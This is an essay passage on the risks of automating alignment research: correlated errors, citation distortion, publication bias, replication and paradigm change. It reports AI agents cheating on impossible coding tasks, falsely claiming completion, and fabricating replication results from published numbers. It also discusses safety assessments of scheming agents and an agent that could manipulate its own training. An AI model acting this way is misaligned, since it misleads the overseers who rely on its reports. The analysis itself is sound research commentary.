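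He and colleagues applied a similar penalty inside a research loop. Their method favours kinds of edit the agent has recently neglected, and rejects proposals that closely resemble any of the last 200 accepted edits. Every ten rounds, it checks progress on a separate benchmark. If the agent's own score has risen much more than the benchmark score, the method returns to an earlier version of the program. The researchers measured the final result on data that neither the agent nor the method had used.

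| Method | Improvement in the agent's own score, relative to the ordinary loop | Share of that improvement found on unused data | Fall in the number of distinct groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 100% | 41% | 68% |
| Penalties for repetition only | 99% | 67% | 28% |
| Separate benchmark only | 95% | 62% | 55% |
| Both | 98% | 74% | 21% |

The penalties improved results on the unused data even without the separate benchmark, which is evidence that narrowing contributed to overfitting. The benchmark check also helped a lot but restored little diversity, so narrowing wasn't the only cause. Raising the temperature had almost no effect on narrowing or overfitting.

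Choosing edits at random from a pool the agent had written at the start produced only about half as much improvement, though a large share of it carried over to the separate benchmarks. On the instruction-following task, the gain on those benchmarks was about 3 points, compared with 4 for the ordinary loop and 7 for the full method. Variety was therefore useful mainly when the agent could still learn from its results.

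## How errors spread through citations and accumulated results

Agents can make the same mistake at the same time, but errors also pass from earlier research to later research. An agent that cites a paper usually accepts its conclusion without repeating the experiment, and later agents may then cite both papers. A mistaken claim can therefore appear better supported without anyone producing new evidence for it. People were doing this long before they had AI systems, and medicine provides a detailed example.

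### How a disputed claim became accepted fact

Inclusion body myositis is a disease that damages muscle. Many researchers came to believe that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, collected the statements of this belief in the medical literature and mapped 675 citations among 242 papers.

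Ten of the papers had data on whether beta amyloid and related molecules were abnormally present in patients' muscle. Four supported the belief that they were, all from one laboratory, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the belief. Three of these six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them. The remaining seven patients had at most five affected fibres each, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten. The laboratory's reputation doesn't explain this, because two of the neglected papers also came from that laboratory.

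Review articles then amplified the belief. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while critical ones reached only 21. Greenberg also counted citation paths, which are chains of papers in which each cites the next. He found 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones. About 95% of all paths ran through four reviews by a single research group, and none of these reviews reported new data on the question.

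Some writers changed the meaning of what they cited. One study found no beta amyloid or its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. The idea that beta amyloid builds up before other damage appears began as a hypothesis, and later papers stated it as fact although nobody had tested it in between. Nine of the 37 citations for this idea were to papers that didn't discuss the timing. Greenberg found similar distortions in eight of nine funded grant proposals.

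Greenberg studied how people came to believe the claim, not whether it was true, and he chose a single case. Others have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes 51 studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies often cited one another, but a paper questioning whether the operation worked received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces claims about irrigation through thousands of documents to look for citation paths that end without a source.

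A survey written by agents could have the same effect as those four reviews. Suppose a paper suggests that a benchmark might measure deception, and a survey reports that it does. Every agent that starts from the survey will then treat a good score as evidence of honesty. The models that Liu and colleagues tested made a related mistake when they turned critical citations into supportive ones. But agents could also help correct such errors. Greenberg thought many researchers were unaware of the critical data, and an agent instructed to trace a claim back to all ten original papers could do so in minutes.

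### When negative results go unpublished

A false claim can become accepted even if nobody misquotes anything. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled this process:

1. Researchers test a claim. If it is false, a test still supports it with probability α. If it is true, a test fails to support it with probability β.
2. They publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones.
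3. Readers update their belief from the published results, unaware that others are missing.
4. Testing continues until belief is high enough for the claim to count as fact, or low enough for people to reject it.

Suppose α is 5% and β is 40%. A published positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.05, or 12. A published negative result multiplies them by 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42. If the claim is false, 100 tests will produce about 5 positive results and 95 negative ones. When researchers publish a tenth of the negative results, the odds change by:

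12^5 × 0.42^9.5 ≈ 67

Readers therefore become much more confident in a false claim. When researchers publish a fifth of the negative results, the same 100 experiments reduce readers' odds that the claim is true to about a fiftieth of their starting value. With these error rates and a strict standard of proof, Nissen and colleagues found that false claims were usually accepted unless negative results were at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones.

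Real publication rates can be lower than that. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies and researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials, but only 3 of the 24 negative trials as negative. They published another 5 negative trials as if they were positive.

When too few negative results are published, demanding more evidence doesn't necessarily help, because each new publication pushes belief in the wrong direction on average. Hidden flexibility in the analysis makes this worse. If researchers report a 5% rate of false positives but the true rate is 25%, a false claim can become accepted even if every negative result is published. Agents that try one statistical model after another, as some of the coding agents in Asher and colleagues' experiment did, would create this problem.

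In Nissen and colleagues' model, people's initial belief in a claim usually made little difference to the outcome, unless the tests were unreliable and the standard of proof was low. False claims were also accepted less often if negative results became easier to publish as a claim gained support, which may happen because such results are surprising. Automated researchers that log every failed run could easily exceed the 20% threshold, provided that later agents read the logs as well as the finished papers. But the model assumes that errors in different tests are independent. If every agent uses the same flawed benchmark, all the tests can be wrong in the same way, and publishing every result won't expose the mistake.

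### Long chains of results

Much research builds one result on another. A team might adopt a benchmark because an earlier paper validated it, use the benchmark to choose a training method, and then study models trained with that method. Suppose a conclusion depends on twenty such steps, and each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty are right is:

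0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

To make the whole chain 95% reliable, each step would have to be about 99.7% reliable.

Checking each step makes a large difference. In the illustration below, each check catches 80% of the errors that reach it, and someone then corrects them.

| Checks on each step | Errors that remain per step | Chance that all twenty steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% |
| One | 1% | 82% |
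| Two independent checks | 0.2% | 96% |
| Two checks with the same blind spots | 1% | 82% |

A second check adds nothing if it misses the same errors as the first. Two copies of one model may be closer to missing the same errors than to missing errors independently.

Testing only the final conclusion helps less. If a test detects 80% of faulty chains and never rejects a sound one, a conclusion that passes has about a 74% chance of resting on twenty correct steps. A failed test also doesn't reveal which step was wrong. The 36% figure is too low for research where several separate lines of evidence support a conclusion, or where a small error in one step doesn't affect the next.

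### Why errors may be harder to find in automated work

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to align the next. Before deploying a new agent, people and existing agents combine the research into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent isn't scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Once deployed, the new agent helps to assess its successor, so a mistake in one assessment can affect the next.

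An assessment can be wrong because individual papers contain errors, such as a mistaken judgement about what an experiment on a weak model implies about a stronger one. It can also be wrong when every paper is sound, if people or agents combine the papers without noticing that they depend on the same assumptions. Human researchers make both kinds of mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the mistakes may be harder to find in automated research:

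- Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss.
- Agents may make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
- Agents with the same weights, training data and training process are likely to produce more closely correlated research than different people would.
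- Agents can produce far more research than people can. Reviewers may have to rush, and the connections between papers become harder to see.
- Solutions for highly capable systems may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. Because people detected this behaviour, it is evidence that agents misreport difficult work, but not that reviewers fail to notice. The argument about human approval applies less to agents trained on results that a program can verify, although fuzzy tasks rarely provide such results. The concern about arguments that people can't follow applies to future systems.

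In most fields, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, though Bowkis and colleagues note that this works less well in psychology than in physics. In alignment, developers who trust an overoptimistic assessment may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. This problem applies mainly to the final assessment. Agents can safely repeat many of the experiments behind it on small models, but those experiments may not show whether the more capable system is safe.

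Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents to make judgements that people can't reliably check. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, but they would need a way to confirm that it had. They could also use scalable oversight to divide a hard judgement into smaller, easier questions. Existing methods don't provide a way to recombine the answers when their errors are correlated, and some of the smaller questions would still be matters of judgement.

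The paper also proposes a test in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another team, helped by agents, tries to find them. It suggests that agents could also condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies for people to check. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and the studies would be scored on how accurate its predictions were. People would have less to read, but they would still need to check the underlying assumptions, because studies would also score well if they helped the agent accurately predict mistaken conclusions.

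### Ten papers with one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues give an example of correlated evidence: ten papers that all suggest a new agent isn't scheming but rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Their example includes no probabilities, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

Suppose that scheming and not scheming seem equally likely at first, and each of ten papers favours not scheming by 2 to 1. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of scheming.

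Now suppose there is a fixed 20% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that none of the papers is informative if it is. In that case the chance of scheming stays at 50%. The overall chance is:

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

The remaining risk is therefore about 10%, a hundred times higher than it appeared. This assumes that the papers' agreement doesn't change the 20% figure. If a false assumption would make every paper look reassuring whether or not the agent was scheming, ten reassuring results would be reason to doubt that assumption, and the risk would be above 10%.

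| Evidence | Remaining chance of scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten independent papers | 0.1% |
| Ten papers that share the assumption | 10% |
| A hundred papers that share the assumption | 10% |
| Ten papers, after a test cuts the chance that the assumption is false to 5% | 2.6% |
| Five papers on each of two unrelated assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being false | 3% |

Adding ninety more papers of the same kind barely reduces the risk. One good test of the assumption removes about three-quarters of it, and splitting the original ten papers between two unrelated approaches helps nearly as much.

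Researchers have to identify a shared assumption before they can test it. Bowkis and colleagues note that some connections between papers are obvious, as when two use the same interpretability technique, but others may be unknown. Connections can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled out this possibility could become unreliable at once.

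### References to papers that don't exist

Fabricated references are becoming more common, even though they should be among the easiest errors to catch. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that one in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

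*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) searched four collections of papers for references that matched no known title, and treated the increase since language models became common as fabricated. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, report the resulting estimate as about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025. The rate was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 0.27% in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive.

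Topaz and colleagues confirmed fabrication in only about 0.004% of the references they checked in the same archive. Their figure covers just over three years, including 2023, when fabrications were much rarer, but differences in method probably explain most of the gap. They excluded references without an identifier, which an invented reference may lack, and according to Practical Neurology, they didn't estimate how many fabrications they missed. An unmatched title, however, may belong to a real work that the databases don't list. Neither study proves that a language model invented any particular reference, and businesses that sell fake papers could be responsible for some of the fabrications.

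AI research has the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nonexistent references in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. Asking a model to check the references may not help. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and reports that they correctly judged whether citations were valid 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

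Specialised tools do better but raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. At those rates, in a set of 10,000 references containing 39 fabrications, it would catch about 38 of them and wrongly flag about 5,000 other references. HalluCiteChecker raised fewer false alarms but missed 15 of the 33 problems.

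A real reference that doesn't support the claim may do more harm than an invented one, because it passes any check that only confirms that the paper exists. Nine citations in Greenberg's network would pass such a check, even though they led to papers with nothing about the timing of the damage.

### AI systems that look for errors

Finding an unsupported citation requires reading the cited paper. SKEPTHICAL, a system of several AI agents, does this automatically. It also checks mathematics with algebra software and runs code to check numerical claims. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested it by inserting 357 errors into 30 recent papers and comparing twelve AI reviewers. SKEPTHICAL was the best at finding citation errors in astrophysics papers. On machine-learning papers, it did no better than the best single model, possibly because models are already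 well trained on that literature.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a system for checking published journal and conference papers. One language model lists objective mistakes, such as invalid proofs and wrong calculations, and another removes false alarms. GPT-5 then suggests corrections for the simple mistakes. Imperfect systems like this can still be useful, since human experts in controlled studies cited by *FLAWS* (2025) also missed major errors and recommended flawed papers for acceptance. But unlike an inserted or objective error, an assumption shared by a whole field has no definite location in a paper, and a reviewer who also holds it may see nothing wrong.

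AI reviewers can also be too generous to papers written by AI. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a system whose papers averaged 6.1 out of 10 from AI reviewers and 3.8 from human reviewers. In another study, an automated review accepted 10 of 45 AI-written manuscripts. When people reviewed those ten, 59% of their reviews identified fabricated or unsupported claims.

### Automated replication

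Repeating an experiment can expose errors that reading a paper can't. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four AI agents 100 machine-learning papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they chose one central result in advance and set a limit on computing time. A separate model graded the attempts by tracing every number to the run that produced it, and gave no credit for numbers copied from the paper. This safeguard matters because agents pushed to confirm a result sometimes used published numbers to invent one, as *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* reported.

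| What the original researchers released | Results reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most agents gave up early. Their most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. Partial success was more common, and the strongest agent got at least a partial result for 67% of the papers when it had to train the model itself.

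Agents could probably do better than these figures suggest, because each agent had one attempt per paper and none ran on the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models have nearly reached the maximum score on CORE-Bench, an easier test in which agents rerun code that is already known to work. For comparison, they cite a 2019 project that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the original code, though it used a different set of papers.

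At these success rates, a failed replication is only weak evidence against the original paper. Suppose that 80% of published results are sound, and that an agent reproduces 40% of the sound results and 2% of the unsound ones. A successful replication raises the chance that a result is sound from 80% to 99%, but a failed one lowers it only to 71%. If the agent could reproduce 90% of sound results, a failure would lower the chance to 29%. Failed replications could then supply many of the negative results missing from Nissen and colleagues' model.

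Agents may improve quickly at replicating research, because developers can train them on it. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) presents an agent called Faraday and 310 practice tasks, made by removing figures of results from 100 papers. The agent has to reproduce the missing figure, so its work can be compared with the original.

The type of replication also matters. Rerunning the original code can reveal a misreported number, but it repeats any bug in the code. Rebuilding the method from the paper's description is a more independent check, but Salunkhe and colleagues' agents did worst at it. Even a rebuild usually keeps the original benchmark, so it can confirm a score without revealing what the benchmark fails to measure.

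## How fast fields abandon failing paradigms

A failed replication can discredit one result, but researchers seldom abandon a paradigm after a single failure, because a paradigm includes many results and the assumptions and methods behind them. The physicist Max Planck doubted that researchers abandon paradigms at all. He wrote that a new scientific truth prevails because its opponents eventually die and younger scientists learn it from the start, not because the opponents are persuaded. If he was right, automation could remove a major cause of delay, since developers can replace a generation of AI models in months, but the historical evidence supports only part of his claim.

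### When persistence is reasonable

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that most scientists spend their careers solving puzzles within a paradigm. When an experiment contradicts the paradigm, they usually suspect the experiment, often correctly. They begin to doubt the paradigm once serious anomalies accumulate, and they leave it only when they have another to adopt. Kuhn thought paradigms are hard to compare because each has its own standards of progress. For example, a lower sycophancy score is progress for someone who works on preference training, but an interpretability researcher may learn nothing from it about what the model is computing.

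In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for whether a research programme is progressive or degenerating. In his account, researchers protect a programme's core assumptions by adjusting less important ones when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain failures after they happen.

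Suppose an interpretability method fails to detect deception in a small model known to deceive. Its supporters reply that small models represent deception too messily. This defence is reasonable if they then predict that the method will work on a larger model, and it does. If the method fails there too, and they then say that it was the wrong kind of deception, the programme has begun to degenerate.

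Research on Alzheimer's disease shows how hard the test is to apply while the work is still going on. The amyloid hypothesis is that a build-up of the protein beta amyloid in the brain starts the disease. Some inherited mutations that change how the body makes this protein cause Alzheimer's early in life, which is strong evidence for the hypothesis. But several drugs that targeted the protein failed in large trials. Supporters said that patients had received the drugs too late, or that the drugs had removed too little amyloid. Critics saw these as excuses. In 2022, a trial found that lecanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid more thoroughly, slowed patients' decline by 27% over 18 months compared with a placebo. Supporters could now cite a successful prediction, but critics replied that patients might not notice such a small benefit, and that amyloid could be one cause among several.

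Lakatos set no deadline for leaving a degenerating programme, because such programmes sometimes recover. His test is therefore more useful for judging a programme's record than for deciding when to abandon it.

### After a leading scientist dies

The most direct test of Planck's remark is Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin's *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. They took the papers each scientist had published as senior author in the five years before death, and used an algorithm to find other papers with similar content. They compared the resulting 3,076 small subfields with 31,142 built in the same way around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive.

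After a scientist's death, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the rise had fully offset the fall. Most of the additional papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. Their work was also unusually influential. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't rise.

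Few of the dead scientists had directly controlled funding or journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on panels that reviewed grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Work by outsiders grew by about 13% after the death of a scientist with above-average citations, compared with about 4% for the rest. Former collaborators may also have kept newcomers away. In the more prominent scientists' subfields, work by outsiders grew by about 14% where few collaborators had served on grant panels, and showed no clear growth where more had. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the subfields could have differed in other ways.

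The newcomers didn't overturn their subfields. They published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues also note that a dominant scientist can help a young field by keeping people on shared methods long enough to make progress. Their evidence covers only the life sciences. It shows that one person's presence can affect who enters a subfield and what ideas they bring, which is a weaker claim than Planck's.

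### Age and the acceptance of new theories

Planck's claim that new theories win because their opponents die has less support. In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond studied how quickly British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Among those who had accepted it by 1869, age was unrelated to how quickly they did so. The small minority who still held out were on average almost ten years older than the others. Age therefore helped to explain who resisted longest, but most of the scientists accepted evolution while the holdouts were still alive.

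Younger biomedical researchers build on recent ideas more often than older ones, according to *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, which analyzed the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946. Teams with a young first author and an experienced last author were the most likely to try newer ideas. This is compatible with the results on evolution, since using a new idea in one paper is a much smaller commitment than giving up a paradigm.

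### The case of the moving continents

From the mid-19th century, most geologists assumed that the continents stayed in place. Alfred Wegener challenged this in 1912, pointing out that the coastlines of Africa and South America fit together and that rocks and fossils on the two sides of the Atlantic match. By the end of the 1920s, almost all geologists dismissed his theory of continental drift.

Wegener's critics had good reasons to reject continental drift, though people often tell the story as an example of closed minds. He couldn't explain how continents would plough through solid ocean floor, and the forces he proposed were far too weak. But the critics were wrong to lose interest in his evidence too, because the matching coastlines and fossils still needed an explanation.

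In the 1950s, British geophysicists revived the idea of continental drift by using magnetism in old rocks to work out where the continents had once been. Harry Hess then proposed that new ocean floor forms at underwater ridges and spreads outwards, carrying the continents with it. In 1963, Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned that if Hess was right, the ocean floor should have matching magnetic stripes on each side of a ridge, because the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. By 1966 ship surveys had found clear examples, and evidence from earthquakes soon followed. By the early 1970s, the great majority of earth scientists had accepted plate tectonics, the theory that grew out of this work.

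The sociologist Peter Messeri later traced this change through the publications of 96 North American earth scientists. While most of the field still rejected the idea that continents move, the scientists who accepted it were usually senior. Those who had accepted it by 1963 had on average been in the profession 19 years longer than those who hadn't. Younger scientists adopted it faster only after opinion turned in 1966. A likely reason is that supporting a disreputable theory can damage a career, and established scientists are less vulnerable to that damage.

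The whole change took more than fifty years, most of which went to getting evidence that could settle the question. After that evidence arrived, the change took only about five more years. We can't tell from one successful revolution how many good ideas never recovered from an early rejection, so the typical delay could be longer.

### Slow turnover in large fields

Adding researchers doesn't necessarily make a field change faster. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each subject every year and correlated each ranking with the next year's, where 1 means the order stayed the same. The typical correlation was 0.25 when a subject produced 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it produced 100,000.

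They also measured how often new papers displaced older ones. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers that cite it tend not to cite the papers it built on.

| Papers published in the field that year | Share that were disruptive | Share in the most disruptive 5% of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

Chu and Evans suggest two explanations. Researchers who face too many papers to keep up with may judge new work by how it relates to famous work, which puts unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage. New ideas that arrive at the same time may also compete for attention, so that none spreads through the whole field. Experienced scientists cited the most famous papers more as their fields grew, so what each generation learned when it was young doesn't fully explain the pattern.

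This evidence isn't enough to prove that size causes stagnation. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider another explanation, that a new field explores several approaches, settles on a good one and then grows because of it. They couldn't rule this out, although field size was still associated with slower turnover after they accounted for time. A field's most famous papers may also stay the same because they are right.

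Automated research could make alignment a very large field within a few years. Agents can read far more than people can, which should reduce information overload. But the people who choose between agendas would still have more papers than they could read, and language models already favour highly cited papers when they suggest references.

### Changes of direction in alignment

Alignment is a young field, and its changes of direction have taken years rather than decades. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, spent much of the 2010s on mathematical theories of how an ideal agent would reason. It began a new set of research projects in 2017, and in December 2020 it announced that this effort had largely failed, because its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to continue. The evidence was three years of progress that the researchers themselves found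 disappointing, rather than an experiment that refuted the work.

Much of the field had already turned to neural networks. *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, dates the start of this shift to around 2015, when OpenAI was founded. The essay attributes the main arguments for the shift to Paul Christiano, who thought people might build highly capable AI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. By about 2018, he and others had proposed several forms of scalable oversight. They also worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT.

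The essay's author accepts that Christiano's forecasts have held up well but objects to what the researchers built. According to the essay, their engineering had little to do with the theory of scalable oversight, and someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done much the same. The author calls this approach "pragmatic alignment". Its supporters justified projects by their expected consequences and almost never publicly criticised colleagues who misused such arguments.

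Christiano argued that avoiding human feedback training would create an "overhang", or unused potential for rapid progress. People would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be faster and more abrupt when they caught on. One critic replies that people used the same reasoning to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding of AI, and that no outcome could refute it, because its defenders can always imagine a worse alternative. In Lakatos's terms, the critic is accusing the programme of degenerating.

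Christiano has also argued that human feedback mattered little to ChatGPT's impact, since training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. The essay counters with OpenAI's finding that raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to a 175-billion-parameter model trained without it. That is good evidence that human feedback made models more useful, but it can't show how much later a product like ChatGPT would have appeared without it. The dispute is partly about this counterfactual, which may be why it was still going on more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

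Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction faster, and for a more specific reason. Interest in sparse autoencoders grew rapidly from late 2023, and in mid-2024 the team released a large set of them for the Gemma 2 models. In March 2025, about 18 months after the method became popular, the team announced that it was giving this research lower priority. It had tested whether the autoencoders helped to detect harmful requests, including jailbreaks unlike those in the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations, did better.

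This result was a fair reason to stop relying on the autoencoders for that task. It was weaker evidence against using them for exploration, because a probe needs labelled examples of what to look for, while an autoencoder may turn up something nobody expected. The team still thought autoencoders could be useful for exploration, and according to Arb's review of 2025, other researchers kept working on them. One team can therefore change its mind quickly without the rest of the field following, and in this case it isn't clear that the field should have followed.

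Having a simple rival method, and a test to compare it with the existing one, probably did a lot to speed up DeepMind's decision. MIRI's researchers had no such test, and neither do the people arguing about overhangs.

### Noticing, accepting and moving

To abandon a failing paradigm, researchers have to get evidence that it is failing, accept that the paradigm itself is at fault, and move to something else. Automation could affect the speed of each step differently.

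**Noticing failure.** Agents help most when cheap experiments can reveal the problem. Suppose that a sound paradigm and an unsound one seem equally likely at first. Each new method has a 10% chance of working if the paradigm is sound and a 1% chance if it isn't. After 10 failures in a row, the chance that the paradigm is sound is:

0.9^10 / (0.9^10 + 0.99^10) ≈ 0.28

After 30 failures, it is about 5%. A human team that tries five methods a year would need six years to try 30, while a team of agents might need a day or two. But the calculation assumes the attempts are independent, and 30 variations on one method would be much weaker evidence.

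More experiments don't help if a method's failure shows no early signs, as when the method works on every current model but would fail on a much more capable one. As with continental drift, alignment researchers may have to wait for a new kind of evidence, which could arrive too late to be useful.

People can find it hard to accept that a paradigm is failing because they have careers, friendships and reputations to protect. *What just happened?* includes an admission that its author, probably afraid of alienating OpenAI, once voted down a post criticising the field's reluctance to challenge powerful institutions. An AI agent has no job to lose and doesn't need to stay on good terms with colleagues. It could also apply Lakatos's test with little effort, by going through a programme's papers and listing which adjustments led to successful predictions and which only explained away a failure.

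Planck expected young scientists to grow up with the new idea, but a new language model learns from decades of accumulated text, most of which still assumes the old paradigm just after a change. Developers could give recent evidence more weight in training or put it in an agent's briefing, but first they would have to accept the new paradigm themselves. Agents can also hold on to an early conclusion without any career at stake, as some agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues appeared to do.

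A scientist who changes fields may need years to learn new methods and win new grants, while agents can change methods within a single run when another method scores better. Moving to a different agenda is harder, because the agents need a new problem and a new way to measure progress. People also still decide where the computing power goes, and those who built their reputations on the old agenda could protect it, much as the collaborators in Azoulay and colleagues' study may have done. Agents could make this easier by producing adjustments and supporting papers quickly enough to make a degenerating programme look productive.

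A field that speeds up only the later stages of abandoning a paradigm could waste more work than before. Suppose researchers take four years to notice that a paradigm is failing, two to accept it and one to move to another, for a total of seven years. If automation halves the time for acceptance and cuts the move to a month, the total falls to about 5.1 years. But if agents also do ten times as much research per year, the field puts the equivalent of 51 years of its former output into the failing paradigm instead of seven. Some of that work would remain useful, as geologists' maps and fossil collections did after plate tectonics. To avoid putting more work into the failing paradigm than before, the field would have to complete all three stages in about eight months.

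## Whether abundant AI labour makes early agendas matter less

A field with enough researchers to pursue several agendas at once doesn't have to abandon a failing one quickly. Alignment has had too few researchers for this, so more work on one agenda has usually meant less on another. Jan Leike proposed automating alignment research in 2022 partly to address this shortage, since an organisation could then buy computing power and use it to produce research. If automation works, early choices of agenda might matter little, because automated researchers could later try everything that people had left out.

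### Ten agendas at once

Anthropic's agents worked for 800 hours in the April experiment, at about $22 an hour. Giving ten agendas that much work each would cost:

10 × 800 × $22 = $176,000

At the August study's figure of $150 an hour for a human researcher, the same 8,000 hours would cost $1.2 million. At AI prices, an organisation could run all ten agendas, including some that people gave up on years ago, without having to predict which is best. It could also repeat the exercise whenever a better model came out. Having an agent return to a neglected agenda takes only a few days of computing, whereas a person who does so may risk years of their career.

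The calculation is more favourable for agendas whose results can be scored. In April, people had already prepared a score, test data and working baselines. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how ideal agents would reason, has no such score, so 800 hours of work on it might produce papers that nobody can rank.

### What later researchers will know

The philosopher Toby Ord made a general case for leaving specific research until later in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). His main reason was that people understand distant problems poorly, which he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may find that they chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway. Later tools might also have made the work much easier. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done early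 has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

The same essay gives reasons to do other kinds of work early. Correcting a field's direction is more valuable the sooner it happens. People trained early have longer to contribute, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Ord thought early work on growth or direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much as other work. His argument therefore suggests that the details of today's methods will matter little, but that choosing which problems to work on is most valuable now.

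The size of these effects depends on how much time remains. When Ord wrote the essay, the median expert in a recent survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, he gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

If such AI is only three years away, there is little time to learn more before acting. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out to Ord that in that case fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each extra hour of work is worth more. This is a reason to do some specific research early as a hedge.

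If abundant AI labour is decades away, many early technical choices will probably stop mattering before it arrives. Fields and organisations can last longer. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years before *Broad Timelines*, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

### Steps that have to happen in order

More researchers can't speed up work in which each step depends on the one before. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, and n agents divide the rest equally, the work goes faster by a factor of:

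speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

When the serial share s is 10%, ten agents work 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand work 9.9 times as fast. The speedup cannot exceed a factor of ten, however many agents are added. The formula is the same as the one for the effective number of independent researchers, with the serial share in place of the correlation between errors.

For example, suppose a project would take one agent ten years, including one year of serial work. A hundred agents would finish in about 13 months, and adding 900 more would save only another month. Faster agents would help more. If half of the serial year is thinking and half is waiting for training runs, agents that think ten times as fast would cut that year to under seven months, six of them spent waiting.

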